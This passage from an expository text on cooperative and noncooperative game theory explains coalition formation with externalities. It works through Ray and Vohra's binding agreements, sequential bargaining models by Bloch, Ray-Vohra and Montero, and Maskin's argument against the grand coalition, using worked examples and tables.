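Ray and Vohra's second example reverses the conclusion. Three people can provide a public good, which everyone can enjoy whether or not he has paid for it. If all three cooperate, each gets 1. If one leaves and the other two keep providing the good, he gets 2 and they get 0.25 each. If all three are on their own, nobody provides the good and each gets 0. The two left behind prefer 0.25 to 0, so they stay together, and the leaver can count on getting 2. However the grand coalition divides its total of 3, somebody gets 1 or less, and that person leaves. The three then get 2.5 in total instead of 3.

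Maskin's game resembles the public good case, since players 1 and 3 would also lose by splitting up. Player 2 therefore has good reason to expect his payoff of 9, unless he also expects the kind of manoeuvre Chander describes.

### Equilibrium binding agreements

Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, had already turned this reasoning into a general theory. They imagine that all the players start in one negotiating room, and that any group may leave for good and move to a room of its own. Players in the same room can commit to a joint plan, but groups in different rooms act noncooperatively, so each group chooses its best plan given what the others do.

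The theory works upwards from the smallest coalitions.

1. When every player is alone, nobody can split any further, so this structure is stable.
2. Next comes a structure with one pair and everyone else alone. The pair's agreement holds unless one partner would earn more with everyone alone.
3. For any coarser structure, an agreement fails if some group can gain by leaving. The group compares what it has now with what it would get in a finer structure that has already passed the test.

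If several groups must leave to reach that finer structure, the first must also have grounds to expect the others to follow. Ray and Vohra require that if any of the other groups stayed, the resulting structure would be unstable, and one of those that stayed would have a reason to leave. When more than one stable structure could follow, the first group is allowed to expect the one it likes best. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that this is optimistic and construct their main examples so that only one outcome can follow each departure.

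Under this definition, the reaction to a departure follows from the players' interests. In the three-firm market, a pair facing a single firm is unstable, and the full cartel holds. In Maskin's game, each pair facing a single player is stable, and the grand coalition fails because it cannot give every member 9. Ray and Vohra found that a cartel of all the firms in the market holds with two, three, four or nine firms, but not with five to eight.

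The theory contradicts a common belief among economists, traced to Ronald Coase, that people who can write binding contracts and know all the facts will take every opportunity for mutual gain. Ray and Vohra prove that with at least three players, each with at least three strategies, there are games in which no equilibrium binding agreement is efficient, even after small changes in the payoffs. In the game they use for the proof, a player who leaves the grand coalition gets 3.7. The other two get 2.7 each if they stay together and 2.6 if they separate, so they stay together. No joint plan gives all three players 3.7, so someone always wants to leave.

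The main limit of the theory is that coalitions can only split. Once a group has left, it can never make an agreement with anyone outside it. Suppose player 2 has left the grand coalition in Maskin's game. He gets 9 and the other two share 13, for a total of 22. All three could gain by reuniting and dividing the grand coalition's 24, but the rules do not allow it. Ray and Vohra call this a serious issue that their model neglects. They add that a return to the grand coalition would not settle the matter either, because another player might then object.

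Yet the restriction also ensures that the theory always has an answer. Abe gives an example with four identical players who get fixed payoffs and cannot pay one another:

| Coalition structure | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All four together | 1 each |
| Three together, one alone | 2 for each of the three, 7 for the one alone |
| Two pairs | 5 each |
| One pair, two alone | 3 for each partner, 6 for each player alone |
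| All apart | 4 each |

If players may regroup freely, no structure is stable under either γ or δ. When all the players are alone, each gets 4, and they gain by forming two pairs, in which each gets 5. One player then gains by leaving his partner, because he gets 6 alone. The members of the remaining pair now get 3 each, so they split up to get 4, and everyone is alone again. The grand coalition and the coalition of three are also unstable, because their members get more on their own.

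Under Ray and Vohra's rules, the two pairs survive, and neither free-rides on the other. A player who leaves his partner can foresee that the other pair will break up as well, which would leave him with 4 instead of 5. Nobody can form a new pair afterwards, so there is no cycle. Whether this prediction is believable depends on whether people who have parted really cannot get back together. Later cooperative theories, including the recursive core, kept the idea that outsiders react in their own interest but changed other parts of the definition.

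### Cartels and treaties with a single coalition

Economists who study cartels and environmental treaties often use a simpler test. They allow only one coalition, which players join or leave one at a time, and assume that each player outside it acts alone. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues applied the test to cartels in 1983. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Scott Barrett (1994) applied it to pollution treaties.

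Suppose all players are alike. Let m(s) be what each member of a coalition of s players gets, and let f(s) be the free-rider payoff, what each outsider gains from that coalition's work. The coalition is stable if

m(s) ≥ f(s − 1) and f(s) ≥ m(s + 1).

The first condition means that no member gains by leaving, and the second that no outsider gains by joining. The term f(s − 1) reflects the stay-together expectation, because the leaver assumes the remaining members will keep their agreement, though they may scale back what they do.

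A public-good example from Ray and Vohra shows why such coalitions tend to be small. If the players together provide y units of the good, each enjoys a benefit of √y. Each unit costs 1. A coalition of s players chooses y to make s√y − y, its members' total benefit less the cost, as large as possible. The best choice is y = s²/4, so each player enjoys s/2. The members divide the cost, which comes to s/4 each. The outsiders pay nothing, because the coalition already provides as much as any of them would want to pay for alone. Therefore

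m(s) = s/2 − s/4 = s/4 and f(s) = s/2.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

No member wants to leave if s/4 ≥ (s − 1)/2, which simplifies to s ≤ 2. A member of a trio gets 0.75 but could get 1 by leaving and letting the other two provide the good. A member of a pair gets 0.5 and would get no more by leaving. No outsider wants to join the pair, because his payoff would fall from 1 to 0.75. The largest stable coalition therefore has two members, whether there are three players or a hundred. With a hundred players, full cooperation would give each of them 25, or 2,500 in total. A pair and 98 free-riders get 99 in total.

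Much of this pessimism comes from expecting the others to stay together after a player leaves. Suppose the same example has four players, who all cooperate and get 1 each. If one leaves and the other three stay together, he gets 1.5. But the trio would not last, because each of its members would rather free-ride on a pair. Once a second player has left, the first gets 1, the same as before, so he has no reason to leave and the coalition of four is an equilibrium binding agreement. Ray and Vohra show that everyone cooperates when the number of players is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). With a hundred players, the grand coalition can shrink to 64 members who provide the good for 36 free-riders. The total payoff is then 2,176, about 22 times what the single-departure test allows.

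Neither figure is a forecast for a real treaty. The single-departure test suits agreements whose remaining members would keep cooperating after one left, and Ray and Vohra's theory suits players who can foresee a long chain of departures and cannot rejoin. The size of the stable coalition also depends on costs and benefits. Barrett found that a treaty can attract many countries, but only when full cooperation would improve little on no cooperation.

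Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, drop the assumption that countries know what will follow a breakdown. In their model, countries cannot make long-term commitments, and they form shared beliefs about the uncertain results of reopening talks. Patient countries can reach an effective agreement after a series of short-lived, ineffective ones, but only if they believe that cooperation is possible and hard to achieve. If they thought cooperation would come easily, reopening talks would look too attractive for any agreement to last.

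A drawback of the single-coalition test for the problem of several coalitions is that it rules out a second agreement among the outsiders by assumption. The ban on joint moves also affects which structures are stable. In the three-firm market with equal shares, a member of the full cartel earns 12 and would earn 16 by leaving, while a member of a pair earns 8 and would earn 9 by leaving, so only three separate firms pass the test. But if all three may move together, they would form the cartel to earn 12 each instead of 9. Then no structure is stable under the stay-together expectation, as Abe reports for markets of this kind.

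### Expectations in the work of 2025 and 2026

Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, return to the γ rule and look for conditions under which a stable coalition structure exists. They call the expectation myopic because a departing group considers only the immediate result, in which the partners it abandoned are alone and the other coalitions stay unchanged. Players in this model rank the possible coalition structures rather than divide money.

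Stability can easily fail here. In one example, each of three players wants a partner, but player 1 prefers player 3, player 3 prefers player 2, and player 2 prefers player 1. Whichever pair forms, one partner prefers the player left out, who would rather join him than stay alone.

Their main condition has two parts. First, all players must agree on which structures are the best few, though they may rank them differently. Second, for any two structures on this list, the first must contain a coalition whose members all prefer the first structure and would all be in different coalitions under the second. Bonifacio and colleagues prove that the core then consists of exactly the structures on the list. A structure off the list is not in the core because everyone would rather move to one on it. A move between two listed structures fails because it needs the consent of players who would lose by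 it.

The results are stronger when each player cares first about his own coalition and considers the others only to break ties. The shared list can then contain only one structure, so the condition amounts to everyone having the same favourite. Unsurprisingly, a series of moves by groups that gain leads from any other structure to that favourite.

Another of their theorems is more useful because it does not require a shared favourite. It concerns absorbing sets, which are minimal sets of structures that the players never leave once they enter. A stable structure is an absorbing set with one member. When players put their own coalition first, the absorbing sets are the same as they would be without externalities, whether a departing group expects the outsiders to help it as much as possible or to harm it as much as possible.

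The theorem does not cover Maskin's game. A player alone might get 9 or 0, and an equal share of the grand coalition's payoff is 8, so he cannot rank being alone above or below being with everyone until he knows what the others do. The same is true of a firm outside a cartel or a country outside a treaty. The theorem therefore shows where the prediction problem disappears, but it does not cover the cases that led economists to study that problem.

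In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) have the leaving group assign a probability to each way the outsiders might organise themselves. The group's worth is its average worth across these possibilities, weighted by these probabilities. The model gives the γ-core if the group is certain that the outsiders will all be alone, and the core under the stay-together expectation if it is certain that they will form one coalition.

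In the three-firm market, let p be the probability that the two firms left behind stay together. With K = 144, a firm that leaves expects

16p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 7p.

An equal share of the cartel is 12, so the firm stays if p is at most 3/7. In Maskin's game, a player who leaves alone expects 9p. The equal share is 8, so the grand coalition holds if every player puts p at 8/9 or less.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos study games with identical players in which the grand coalition earns more than any other structure. They prove that, when externalities are positive, the core contains the equal split if two conditions hold. The first is that, with three players, someone who leaves alone thinks it sufficiently unlikely that the other two will stay together. The second is that, as the number of players grows from n to n + 1, the amount that a group of a given size expects from leaving falls to at most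 n/(n + 1) of its former level.

The proof adds one player at a time. An extra player does not reduce the grand coalition's worth, so each player's equal share falls to no less than n/(n + 1) of what it was. What a group expects from leaving falls by at least as large a proportion. So if no group gained by leaving before the new player arrived, none gains afterwards. In a second version, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos restrict the beliefs further to cover games in which even the most pessimistic group's prospects fall more slowly than this. With negative externalities the argument is similar, but groups must become more inclined to expect large coalitions among the outsiders.

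They defend the condition for positive externalities by arguing that outsiders find it harder to coordinate as their number grows, so a group should think large outside coalitions less likely. They also present the beliefs as a rule of thumb for people who cannot work out what the outsiders will do. This fits many real negotiations, since ten outsiders can divide into coalitions in 115,975 ways.

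But Lekeas and Stamatopoulos make clear that the beliefs need not match what the outsiders actually do. With only three players, this is easy to check. The two firms left behind in the cartel example earn more apart, so p should be close to 0, and the cartel is safer than the limit of 3/7 suggests. In Maskin's game, the two players left behind lose all 13 if they separate. If they cannot bring the leaver back, p should be close to 1, which is above 8/9, the highest value at which the grand coalition holds together.

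## Bargaining models in which several coalitions form, 1996 to 1999

In the late 1990s, economists modelled coalition formation as a game in which players propose coalitions one after another. Each player can work out from the rules what the others will do next, so a group considering leaving does not have to guess whether the remaining players will stay together. The players often end up in several coalitions, so models with several coalitions existed before Maskin first criticised the grand-coalition assumption in 2003.

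### Bloch's game

A bargaining game needs a protocol, which sets out who proposes, who responds and what happens after a refusal. The protocol in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* works as follows.

1. A fixed order ranks the players. The first player proposes a coalition that includes himself.
2. The other members of the proposed coalition say yes or no, one at a time, in the same order.
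3. If one of them refuses, the proposal lapses and the player who refused makes the next one.
4. If all accept, the coalition forms and its members leave the game for good. They cannot split up, admit anyone else or join another coalition later.
5. The first remaining player in the order makes a new proposal, and so on until everyone belongs to a coalition. A player may also propose to stay alone.

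In this game, each player's payoff in every coalition structure is fixed in advance, so the players do not bargain over money. Negotiating does not reduce their payoffs, but players who never reach an agreement get zero.

Abe's game with four identical players, from the previous section, shows how the rules work. If players 1 and 2 form a pair, player 3 could propose a second pair to player 4, but both do better alone, with 6 each instead of 5. Players 1 and 2 then get 3 each. Player 2 foresees this and refuses player 1's offer. Larger coalitions give their members even less, so all four players stay alone and get 4 each, although two pairs would have given everyone 5.

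The two pairs did survive as an equilibrium binding agreement, because each pair would break up if the other did. In Bloch's game, agreements are irrevocable, so players 1 and 2 cannot dissolve their pair when players 3 and 4 fail to form another. By forming a pair, they would commit themselves to a payoff of 3 each.

With other payoffs, several coalitions do form. In one of Bloch's applications, five voters need four votes to win. The voters arrive in a random order, except that members of the same coalition arrive together, and each voter's payoff is the probability that he is the fourth to arrive and so decides the outcome. In one equilibrium there are two pairs and a single voter. Each member of a pair decides the outcome with probability ¼. The single voter never does, because he can only arrive first, third or fifth. In the other equilibrium, four voters form a coalition and each of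 them also gets ¼.

Bloch looks for a stationary equilibrium, in which players base their actions only on who is still bargaining, which coalitions have formed and the current offer. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. Suppose player a most wants to pair up with b, b with c, and c with a. Since b prefers c to a, b will pair with a only if c would turn b down. But c would do that only if a were willing to accept c, and a won't accept c while b is willing to accept a. The pair can still form if players can keep count of past offers. For example, b could accept a's offer only if a has made it an odd number of times. Such a plan is consistent, but it doesn't predict well how people negotiate.

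The problem disappears when the players are identical and those in coalitions that form later never get more than those in coalitions that form earlier. Bloch took this second condition from early work by Ray and Vohra. Without it, a player might refuse a good offer in order to end up in a later coalition. When both conditions hold, players care only about how many partners they have, and the game reduces to choosing coalition sizes. The first player announces the size of his coalition, the next player outside it announces the size of the second, and so on until no one is left.

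The fixed payoffs are harder to defend. They suit partners who always share equally, or players whose payoffs come from a later stage they can't influence. But most negotiations cover both who joins and who gets what. Bloch named bargaining over the shares as the main topic for future research.

### Bargaining over shares

Ray and Vohra had been working on that problem at the same time. Their 1999 model keeps the same order of moves. A player makes a proposal, the proposed members answer in turn, and whoever refuses makes the next proposal. Once a coalition forms, its members leave the game permanently. But the proposer now has to propose both a coalition and a division of its worth. Since this worth may depend on coalitions that have yet to form, the proposer must offer a division for every coalition structure that is still possible.

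Refusing an offer causes delay. A payoff that arrives one round later is worth δ times as much, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Patient players have a δ close to 1.

This small cost determines the shares. Suppose that t identical players form a coalition worth V, and let x be the proposer's payoff. Anyone who refuses becomes the next proposer and can get x one round later, so he will accept δx now and nothing less. The proposer pays this to each of the t − 1 others and keeps the rest:

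x = V − (t − 1)δx, and therefore x = V / (1 + δ(t − 1)).

As δ approaches 1, x approaches V/t, so identical partners share almost equally. Bloch had to assume equal shares, whereas here they arise because each partner could take over as proposer. The limit also implies that a patient proposer wants the coalition with the highest worth per member.

That worth depends on what the remaining players do afterwards, so Ray and Vohra work backwards from the end of the game. Let d be the list of sizes of the coalitions that have already formed. Their algorithm finds t(d), the size of the next coalition.

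1. If only one player remains, t(d) = 1.
2. Now suppose the answer is known for every situation in which fewer players remain. For any size t that could form next, these answers give all the later coalitions too. Call the complete structure that results c(d, t).
3. Set t(d) equal to the size t that gives the highest worth per member,

 v(t, c(d, t)) / t.

If several sizes tie, take the largest.
4. Continue back to the start of the game, when d is empty. Then run the rule forwards to find which coalitions form.

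For the public-good example of the previous section, the algorithm takes two steps:

| Situation | Size of next coalition | What follows | Each member gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player has left alone | 1 | The last player is alone too | 0 |
| One player has left alone | **2** | Nobody remains | 0.25 |
| Start of the game | 3 | Nobody remains | 1 |
| Start of the game | 2 | The last player is alone | 0.25 |
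| Start of the game | **1** | The other two form a pair | 2 |

The first player stays alone and the other two form a pair.

The result is the same in a simplified version of Maskin's game, where every pair earns 13 instead of 12, 13 or 14 depending on its members. At the start, a player would get 8 in the grand coalition and 6.5 in a pair, but is sure to get 9 by staying alone. The first player therefore stays out.

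### Cartels with more than three firms

In the three-firm market of the previous section, the full cartel survives because two firms left behind would break up. Ray and Vohra extend this to any number of identical firms that choose how much to produce. With n firms, L of them stay alone and the other n − L form a single cartel, where L is the smallest whole number, starting from zero, for which

n − L < (L + 2)² + 1.

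For n = 4, L = 0 works because 4 is less than 5. For n = 5, L = 0 fails because 5 is not less than 5, but L = 1 works because 4 is less than 10. For n = 10, L = 0 fails again, but L = 1 works because 9 is less than 10. The table gives the earnings when K = 144, as before.

| Firms | Outsiders | Firms in the cartel | Each outsider earns | Each cartel member earns | Equal share of a full cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
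| 4 | 0 | 4 | – | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 1.78 | 3.6 |

With four firms, no firm gains by staying out of the cartel. If one did, the other three would compete, because they would earn 5.76 each by competing but only 5.33 each (16 in total) as a cartel. The firm that stayed out would then also earn 5.76, less than the 9 it would earn in the full cartel.

With ten firms, if one stays out, the other nine earn 1.78 each as a cartel but only 1.19 if all ten compete, so they are better off together. A second firm would also like to stay out, but the remaining eight would then earn only 1.13 each as a cartel and would compete instead, so the second firm does better by joining. In general, firms stay out until those remaining form the smallest cartel that is more profitable than competing. With a hundred firms, eight stay out and 92 join.

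With five firms, once one has stayed out, the other four earn exactly 4 each whether they form a cartel or compete. In Bloch's version, which assumes equal shares and no loss from delay, they may do either. The market may therefore have a cartel of four, or a cartel of five, because the first firm has no reason to stay out if the others would compete. Bargaining over shares breaks the tie, because the proposer keeps slightly more than an equal share. With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 16/3.7 = 4.32 of the four-firm cartel's earnings, and so proposes that cartel.

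Under the theory of equilibrium binding agreements, all nine firms could form a cartel, whereas here one stays out and the other eight form a cartel. The size of the cartel in the same market depends on whether firms start in a single coalition and leave it or start separately and join one.

### When the algorithm gives the right answer

Ray and Vohra prove that their game always has a stationary equilibrium if proposers may choose their partners at random. This improves on the game with fixed payoffs, but the algorithm describes the outcome only under further conditions.

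The players must be patient, with δ above some threshold that depends on the game, and they must use stationary strategies. Without stationarity, games with three or more players have a very large number of equilibria, even when there are no externalities. Ray and Vohra concede that they have no logically convincing way to rule these out, but they defend stationary behaviour as interesting in its own right and perhaps a natural focus for the players' expectations.

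The remaining condition is that every proposer has some chance of making an acceptable offer. Ray and Vohra prove that patient players then form coalitions of the sizes the algorithm gives. The condition can fail because a player who would rather belong to a coalition that forms later may deliberately make an unacceptable offer, so that whoever refuses it has to propose instead. An equilibrium without any delay exists if, at every stage, the next coalition earns at least as much per member as the one after it. In the public-good example, the outsider gets 2 and each member of the pair gets 0.25, so nobody wants to wait.

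Even then, there may be another equilibrium with different coalitions. Ray and Vohra give an example with five identical players:

| Coalition structure | What each coalition earns |
|---|---|
| Four together, one alone | 6 for the four, 1 for the one alone |
| Three together, two together | 3 for the three, 8 for the two |
| Three together, two alone | 10 for the three, 0 for each player alone |
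| Two together, three alone | 0.1 for the two, 3 for each player alone |
| Any other structure | 0 |

The zeros stand for very small positive amounts. The algorithm gives a coalition of four, whose members get 1.5 each, and a single player, who gets 1. This is the outcome of an equilibrium without delay.

In another equilibrium, players 1, 2 and 3 form a coalition and get about 1 each, after which players 4 and 5 form a pair and get 4 each. If player 4 or 5 has to move first, he makes player 1 an offer that player 1 is sure to refuse. Player 1 then proposes the coalition of three. He cannot gain by inviting player 4 as well, because player 4 expects almost 4 from waiting and players 2 and 3 would get about 1 each, which would leave nothing of the four-player coalition's 6. If players 4 and 5 formed their pair at the start, the other three would stay alone to get 3 each, leaving the pair with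 0.1.

In both outcomes, each player responds sensibly to what the others are expected to do. Because the players are identical, the payoffs don't explain why players 4 and 5, rather than any others, wait. The players also earn more in total in the second outcome, 11 instead of 7. Ray and Vohra need a stronger condition on payoffs to rule that outcome out, and the cartel market satisfies it. In that market, patient players form coalitions of the same sizes in every stationary equilibrium.

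### Who proposes first, and who proposes next

When the players differ, the outcome can depend on who proposes first. Ray and Vohra show this in an example with three players and no externalities. Players 1 and 2 together earn 3, all three together earn 4, and every other coalition earns nothing.

If player 1 or 2 starts, these two form a pair, share its value of 3 almost equally and leave player 3 out. If player 3 starts, he proposes the grand coalition, offers players 1 and 2 about 1.5 each, which is what they could get as a pair, and keeps about 1.

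Players 1 and 2 don't invite player 3, even though the grand coalition earns 1 more than the pair, because he would demand slightly more than the 1 he adds. His demand is this high only because the rules let a player who refuses an offer make the next one. With δ = 0.9, he would get about 1.16 as proposer, so he would accept no less than 1.04 now.

Montero (2022), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, studied what happens without this rule. The first version was a discussion paper from 1999, the year Ray and Vohra's article appeared. A random draw chooses the proposer in every round, so a player who refuses an offer may not get to propose next, and the others may form a coalition without him. He will therefore accept δ times his expected payoff before the draw, which is less than δ times what he would get as proposer.

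This difference affects even the simplified version of Maskin's game in which every pair earns 13. Suppose the three players are equally likely to propose and almost perfectly patient. If everyone always proposed the grand coalition, each player would expect 8, and a proposer would do better by staying alone for 9. If proposers always stayed alone, each player would expect a third of 22 (9 + 13), or 7⅓. A proposer could then offer the other two 7⅓ each to join the grand coalition and keep 9⅓ of its 24, which is more than the 9 from staying alone.

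In the equilibrium that treats all players alike, a proposer therefore mixes the two plans, choosing the grand coalition with probability ¼ and staying alone with probability ¾. Each player then expects 7.5, and the proposer gets 9 either way. Under Ray and Vohra's rules, by contrast, a player who refused to join the grand coalition could stay alone and get 9. Nobody would join for much less than that, so the grand coalition never forms. The two games have the same payoffs and differ only in who makes the next proposal after a refusal.

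Montero finds that choosing proposers at random removes one source of delay. Players always reach agreement at once if merging never lowers coalitions' combined payoff while the others stay as they are, and if every coalition with two or more members earns a positive payoff. But the coalitions they form may be inefficient. For patient players to form the grand coalition immediately, their expected payoffs must lie in the core of a characteristic function that assigns each coalition what it would earn if it formed first and the outsiders then reacted as they do in equilibrium.

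Two of Montero's examples show how this deals with the prediction problem. In both, three players earn 9 together, any pair earns 5, and each player is equally likely to propose, so each would expect 3 from the grand coalition. In one game, player 1 earns 4 alone if the other two form a pair, which they will do because they earn nothing apart. Player 1 therefore prefers to stay alone when he gets the chance, and the grand coalition fails if the players are patient enough. In the other game, player 1 earns 4 alone only if players 2 and 3 also stay apart. If he stayed alone, they would form a pair and he would earn nothing, so the 4 gives him no reason to do so, and the grand coalition can form.

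Neither protocol is better for efficiency in general. Consider two games with five identical players and no externalities, in which Montero compares the results:

| Worth of a coalition with 2, 3, 4 and 5 members | Refuser proposes next | Random proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 14, 18, 0 | Three together, total 14 | Four together, total 18 |
| 5, 14, 18, 19 | Three and then two together, total 19 | Four together, total 18 |

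When the player who refuses an offer makes the next one, the partners share almost equally, so a proposer prefers a coalition of three, whose members get 4.67 each, to a coalition of four, whose members get 4.5 each. When the next proposer is chosen at random, the others accept about 3.6 each because they fear being left out, so the proposer can form a coalition of four and keep about 7.2. In the first row's game this larger coalition raises the total, but in the other game it prevents the last two players from forming a pair worth 5.

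Montero sees drawbacks in both rules. If a player who refuses an offer always proposes next, a seller facing many buyers splits the gain about evenly with the buyer he deals with, as though the others did not compete for the sale. If proposers are drawn at random, a proposer can get twice as much as his partners, however patient they are. The random draw can also lead to several equilibria in which players agree without delay. In another game, five identical players may form a coalition of three and a pair, or a coalition of four and a single player. Each outcome is stable because it determines what players expect to get if they refuse an offer.

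### Removing the dependence on the protocol

Theorists who want to predict real coalitions rarely know the order in which people will speak, so they need either evidence about the protocol or results that hold when it changes. Bloch already thought that the fixed order created an artificial difference between players who might otherwise be alike, and called for conditions under which the order would not matter.

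One response is to keep only the outcomes that arise under every order. Kóczy (2006), in *Sequential Coalition Formation and the Core in the Presence of Externalities*, modified Bloch's game and showed that these outcomes coincide with a version of the recursive core, a solution from cooperative theory. This approach makes fewer predictions, but they are more reliable. In Ray and Vohra's example with worths of 3 and 4, for instance, neither the pair nor the grand coalition forms under every order.

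Zhang and Xue (2012) replaced the fixed order with bidding for the right to propose, but kept agreements irreversible. They found that bidding makes an efficient outcome easier to reach. This suggests that some of the inefficiency in the earlier models comes from giving one player the first move without bidding. In the public-good example, that move is worth 2 to the player who gets it, while the others end up with 0.25.

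A more recent approach divides each coalition's worth by stated principles instead of a bargaining protocol, so the shares don't depend on who proposes first. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025), a coalition's members choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each could get individually. The division must also give every group within the coalition at least what it could get by leaving. Coalitions still act noncooperatively towards each other.

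### Agreements that nobody can reopen

Changing the protocol would not address the other main objection, that agreements are irrevocable. In the public-good example, the pair could offer the outsider 2.2 of the grand coalition's 3 to come back and keep 0.4 each, which would benefit all three. The rules forbid this, because anyone who has formed a coalition, even alone, has left the bargaining for good.

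Bloch acknowledged the importance of this commitment, which makes coalitions form one after another, prevents them from competing for members, and guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Montero calls the ban on enlarging a coalition perhaps the most controversial assumption of the model, since firms often merge again and trade agreements often admit new countries. The assumption fits agreements that require costly and irreversible steps. For example, railway companies that have built their lines to a common gauge cannot easily switch to another.

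Ray and Vohra answered the objection in a footnote to the public-good example. They accept that if players could renegotiate every agreement, the outcome ought to be efficient, because the other two could always tempt the outsider back. But they ask what gives him his strong bargaining position unless he actually leaves, and what would stop someone else from taking it after he returns. If he came back for 2.2, each of the others would have 0.4 and could hope for 2 by leaving in turn.

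They think a satisfactory answer may require a model of how agreements change over time, and they describe their own approach as only one of many. Researchers later attempted this with models that allow renegotiation. By 2013, Ray and Vohra had concluded that permanently binding agreements often lead to inefficient outcomes, and that allowing renegotiation restores efficiency under certain conditions, such as when there are no externalities, but not in general.

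## Maskin's argument against the grand coalition, 2003 to 2016

By the end of the 1990s, economists had bargaining models in which players could end up in several separate coalitions, while cooperative theory still mostly studied how to divide the worth of the grand coalition. Maskin took up this mismatch in 2003 as president of the Econometric Society. He gave his presidential lecture in Stockholm, Panama City, Evanston and Sydney (Maskin 2019, *Curriculum Vitae*). The text of the lecture is hard to find, but de Clippel and Serrano describe its bargaining procedure and theorems in their comment.

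In June 2004 Maskin gave a lecture in Toulouse titled *What's Wrong with Cooperative Game Theory (and the Coase Theorem)?* The Coase theorem is the belief, mentioned earlier, that people who can write binding contracts will take every opportunity for mutual gain. He followed the lecture with two short texts, a commentary printed in 2011 and the 2016 chapter, which appeared in a volume on open problems in mathematics that John Nash co-edited.

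### Three linked faults

The commentary is mainly about Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing his own strategy alone. Along the way, Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, asks why economists came to prefer this noncooperative concept to cooperative ones. He gives three related reasons:

- Most cooperative theory ignores externalities.
- It assumes that the players reach an efficient outcome.
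- It supposes that the grand coalition forms.

When the game is superadditive, the last fault follows from the one before it, as the four-step argument in the first section shows. Correcting only the first fault is therefore not enough, as the values proposed from 1977 on illustrate.

Maskin supports his claim that all three assumptions clash with economics with a single model, a market in which two firms each choose how much to produce. In the version used earlier, each firm earns 16 on its own, while the two could earn 36 together as a monopoly. Each firm's profit depends on the other's output, the outcome is inefficient for the firms, and no grand coalition forms.

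The two-firm market is a weak example for this purpose. The firms stay apart because the model does not let them sign a contract. If they could sign one, each would gain 2 from an even split of the 36, and neither could free-ride on a coalition of other firms, since there are no others. The example does show that economists often study situations without binding agreements, but Maskin needed a third player to show that players who are free to sign a contract would still stay apart.

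### Bidding for the players who arrive later

The Shapley value can also be described in terms of players who arrive one by one, but in that description each player receives the value he adds. In Maskin's procedure, as de Clippel and Serrano describe it, players bargain when they arrive.

1. The first player offers the second a payment to join him. A player who accepts lets the first represent him in all later negotiations.
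2. If the second player accepts, the first makes an offer to the third. If the second refuses, both bid for the third, who may accept either bid or neither.
3. The bargaining goes on in this way until the last player has answered. The leader of each coalition then chooses the plan that earns it the most, given what the other coalitions do, and pays the players he has signed.

Rivals bid at the same time, and such a contest can have several equilibria. Maskin selects the one that matches a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the loser's bid.

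The 2016 chapter applies this to the game in which pairs are worth 12, 13 and 14, the grand coalition is worth 24, and a free rider gets 9 from the public good that the pair produces. Suppose the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 1 can decide what to do by first working out what would happen if player 2 turned him down.

1. Players 1 and 2 would then compete for player 3. With player 3, player 1 would have 13 to share. If he lost, he would free-ride on the pair {2,3} and get 9. He is therefore willing to bid 13 − 9 = 4.
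2. Player 2 is willing to bid 14 − 9 = 5 by the same reasoning. He wins, pays 4 and keeps 10. Player 3 accepts the 4 because players 1 and 2 are apart, so he has no pair to free-ride on.
3. Player 2 can thus secure 10 by refusing, and player 1 has to offer him that much to sign him up.
4. Once players 1 and 2 have signed, player 3 does have a pair to free-ride on. Player 1 has to pay him 9.
5. Uniting everyone costs player 1 a total of 19 and leaves him 5. If he lets player 2 go, players 2 and 3 form a pair and he gets 9.

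So player 1 stands aside. The payoffs are 9, 10 and 4, a total of 23 when 24 was possible.

The result does not depend on the choice of equilibrium. Player 2 could also recruit player 3 at any price up to 5, which would leave player 2 with between 9 and 10. Player 1 would then keep at most 6 by uniting everyone, well below 9.

Maskin works out only this order and adds that the other five end similarly. They do:

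| Order of arrival | Bids for the last player | Second player can secure | First player keeps if he unites everyone | First player gets if he does not | Coalitions | Payoffs of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 from 1, 5 from 2 | 10 | 5 | 9 | {2,3} and {1} | 9, 10, 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 from 1, 5 from 3 | 11 | 4 | 9 | {2,3} and {1} | 9, 3, 11 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 5 from 2, 4 from 1 | 9 | 6 | 10 | {2,3} and {1} | 9, 10, 4 |
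| 2, 3, 1 | 3 from 2, 4 from 3 | 10 | 5 | 9 | {1,3} and {2} | 3, 9, 10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5 from 3, 3 from 1 | 9 | 6 | 11 | {2,3} and {1} | 9, 3, 11 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 from 3, 3 from 2 | 9 | 6 | 10 | {1,3} and {2} | 3, 9, 10 |

In half the orders of arrival, the first player wins the bidding and earns more than he would by free-riding. Of the two early arrivals, the one who would earn less with the latecomer is left alone. Player 3, the most productive partner, is therefore never alone, so the pair {1,2} never forms. The last player to arrive does worst, getting only 3 or 4.

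If all six orders are equally likely, the players get 7, 7⅓ and 8⅓ on average, which is less than their Shapley values of 7.5, 8 and 8.5. Before they know the order, all three would therefore gain from a contract to share the 24 according to the Shapley value. But anyone who declined while the other two signed with each other would get 9, so the same problem arises one stage earlier.

### Why 24 is not enough

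Even without a procedure, three players who each expect 9 from leaving want a total of 27, and there are only 24. The procedure makes the shortfall a little larger. In the order 1, 2, 3, player 1 can get 9 by standing aside, player 2 can get 10 by refusing, and player 3 can get 9 once the others have signed, for a total of 28. The total is 29 when players 1 and 3 arrive before player 2.

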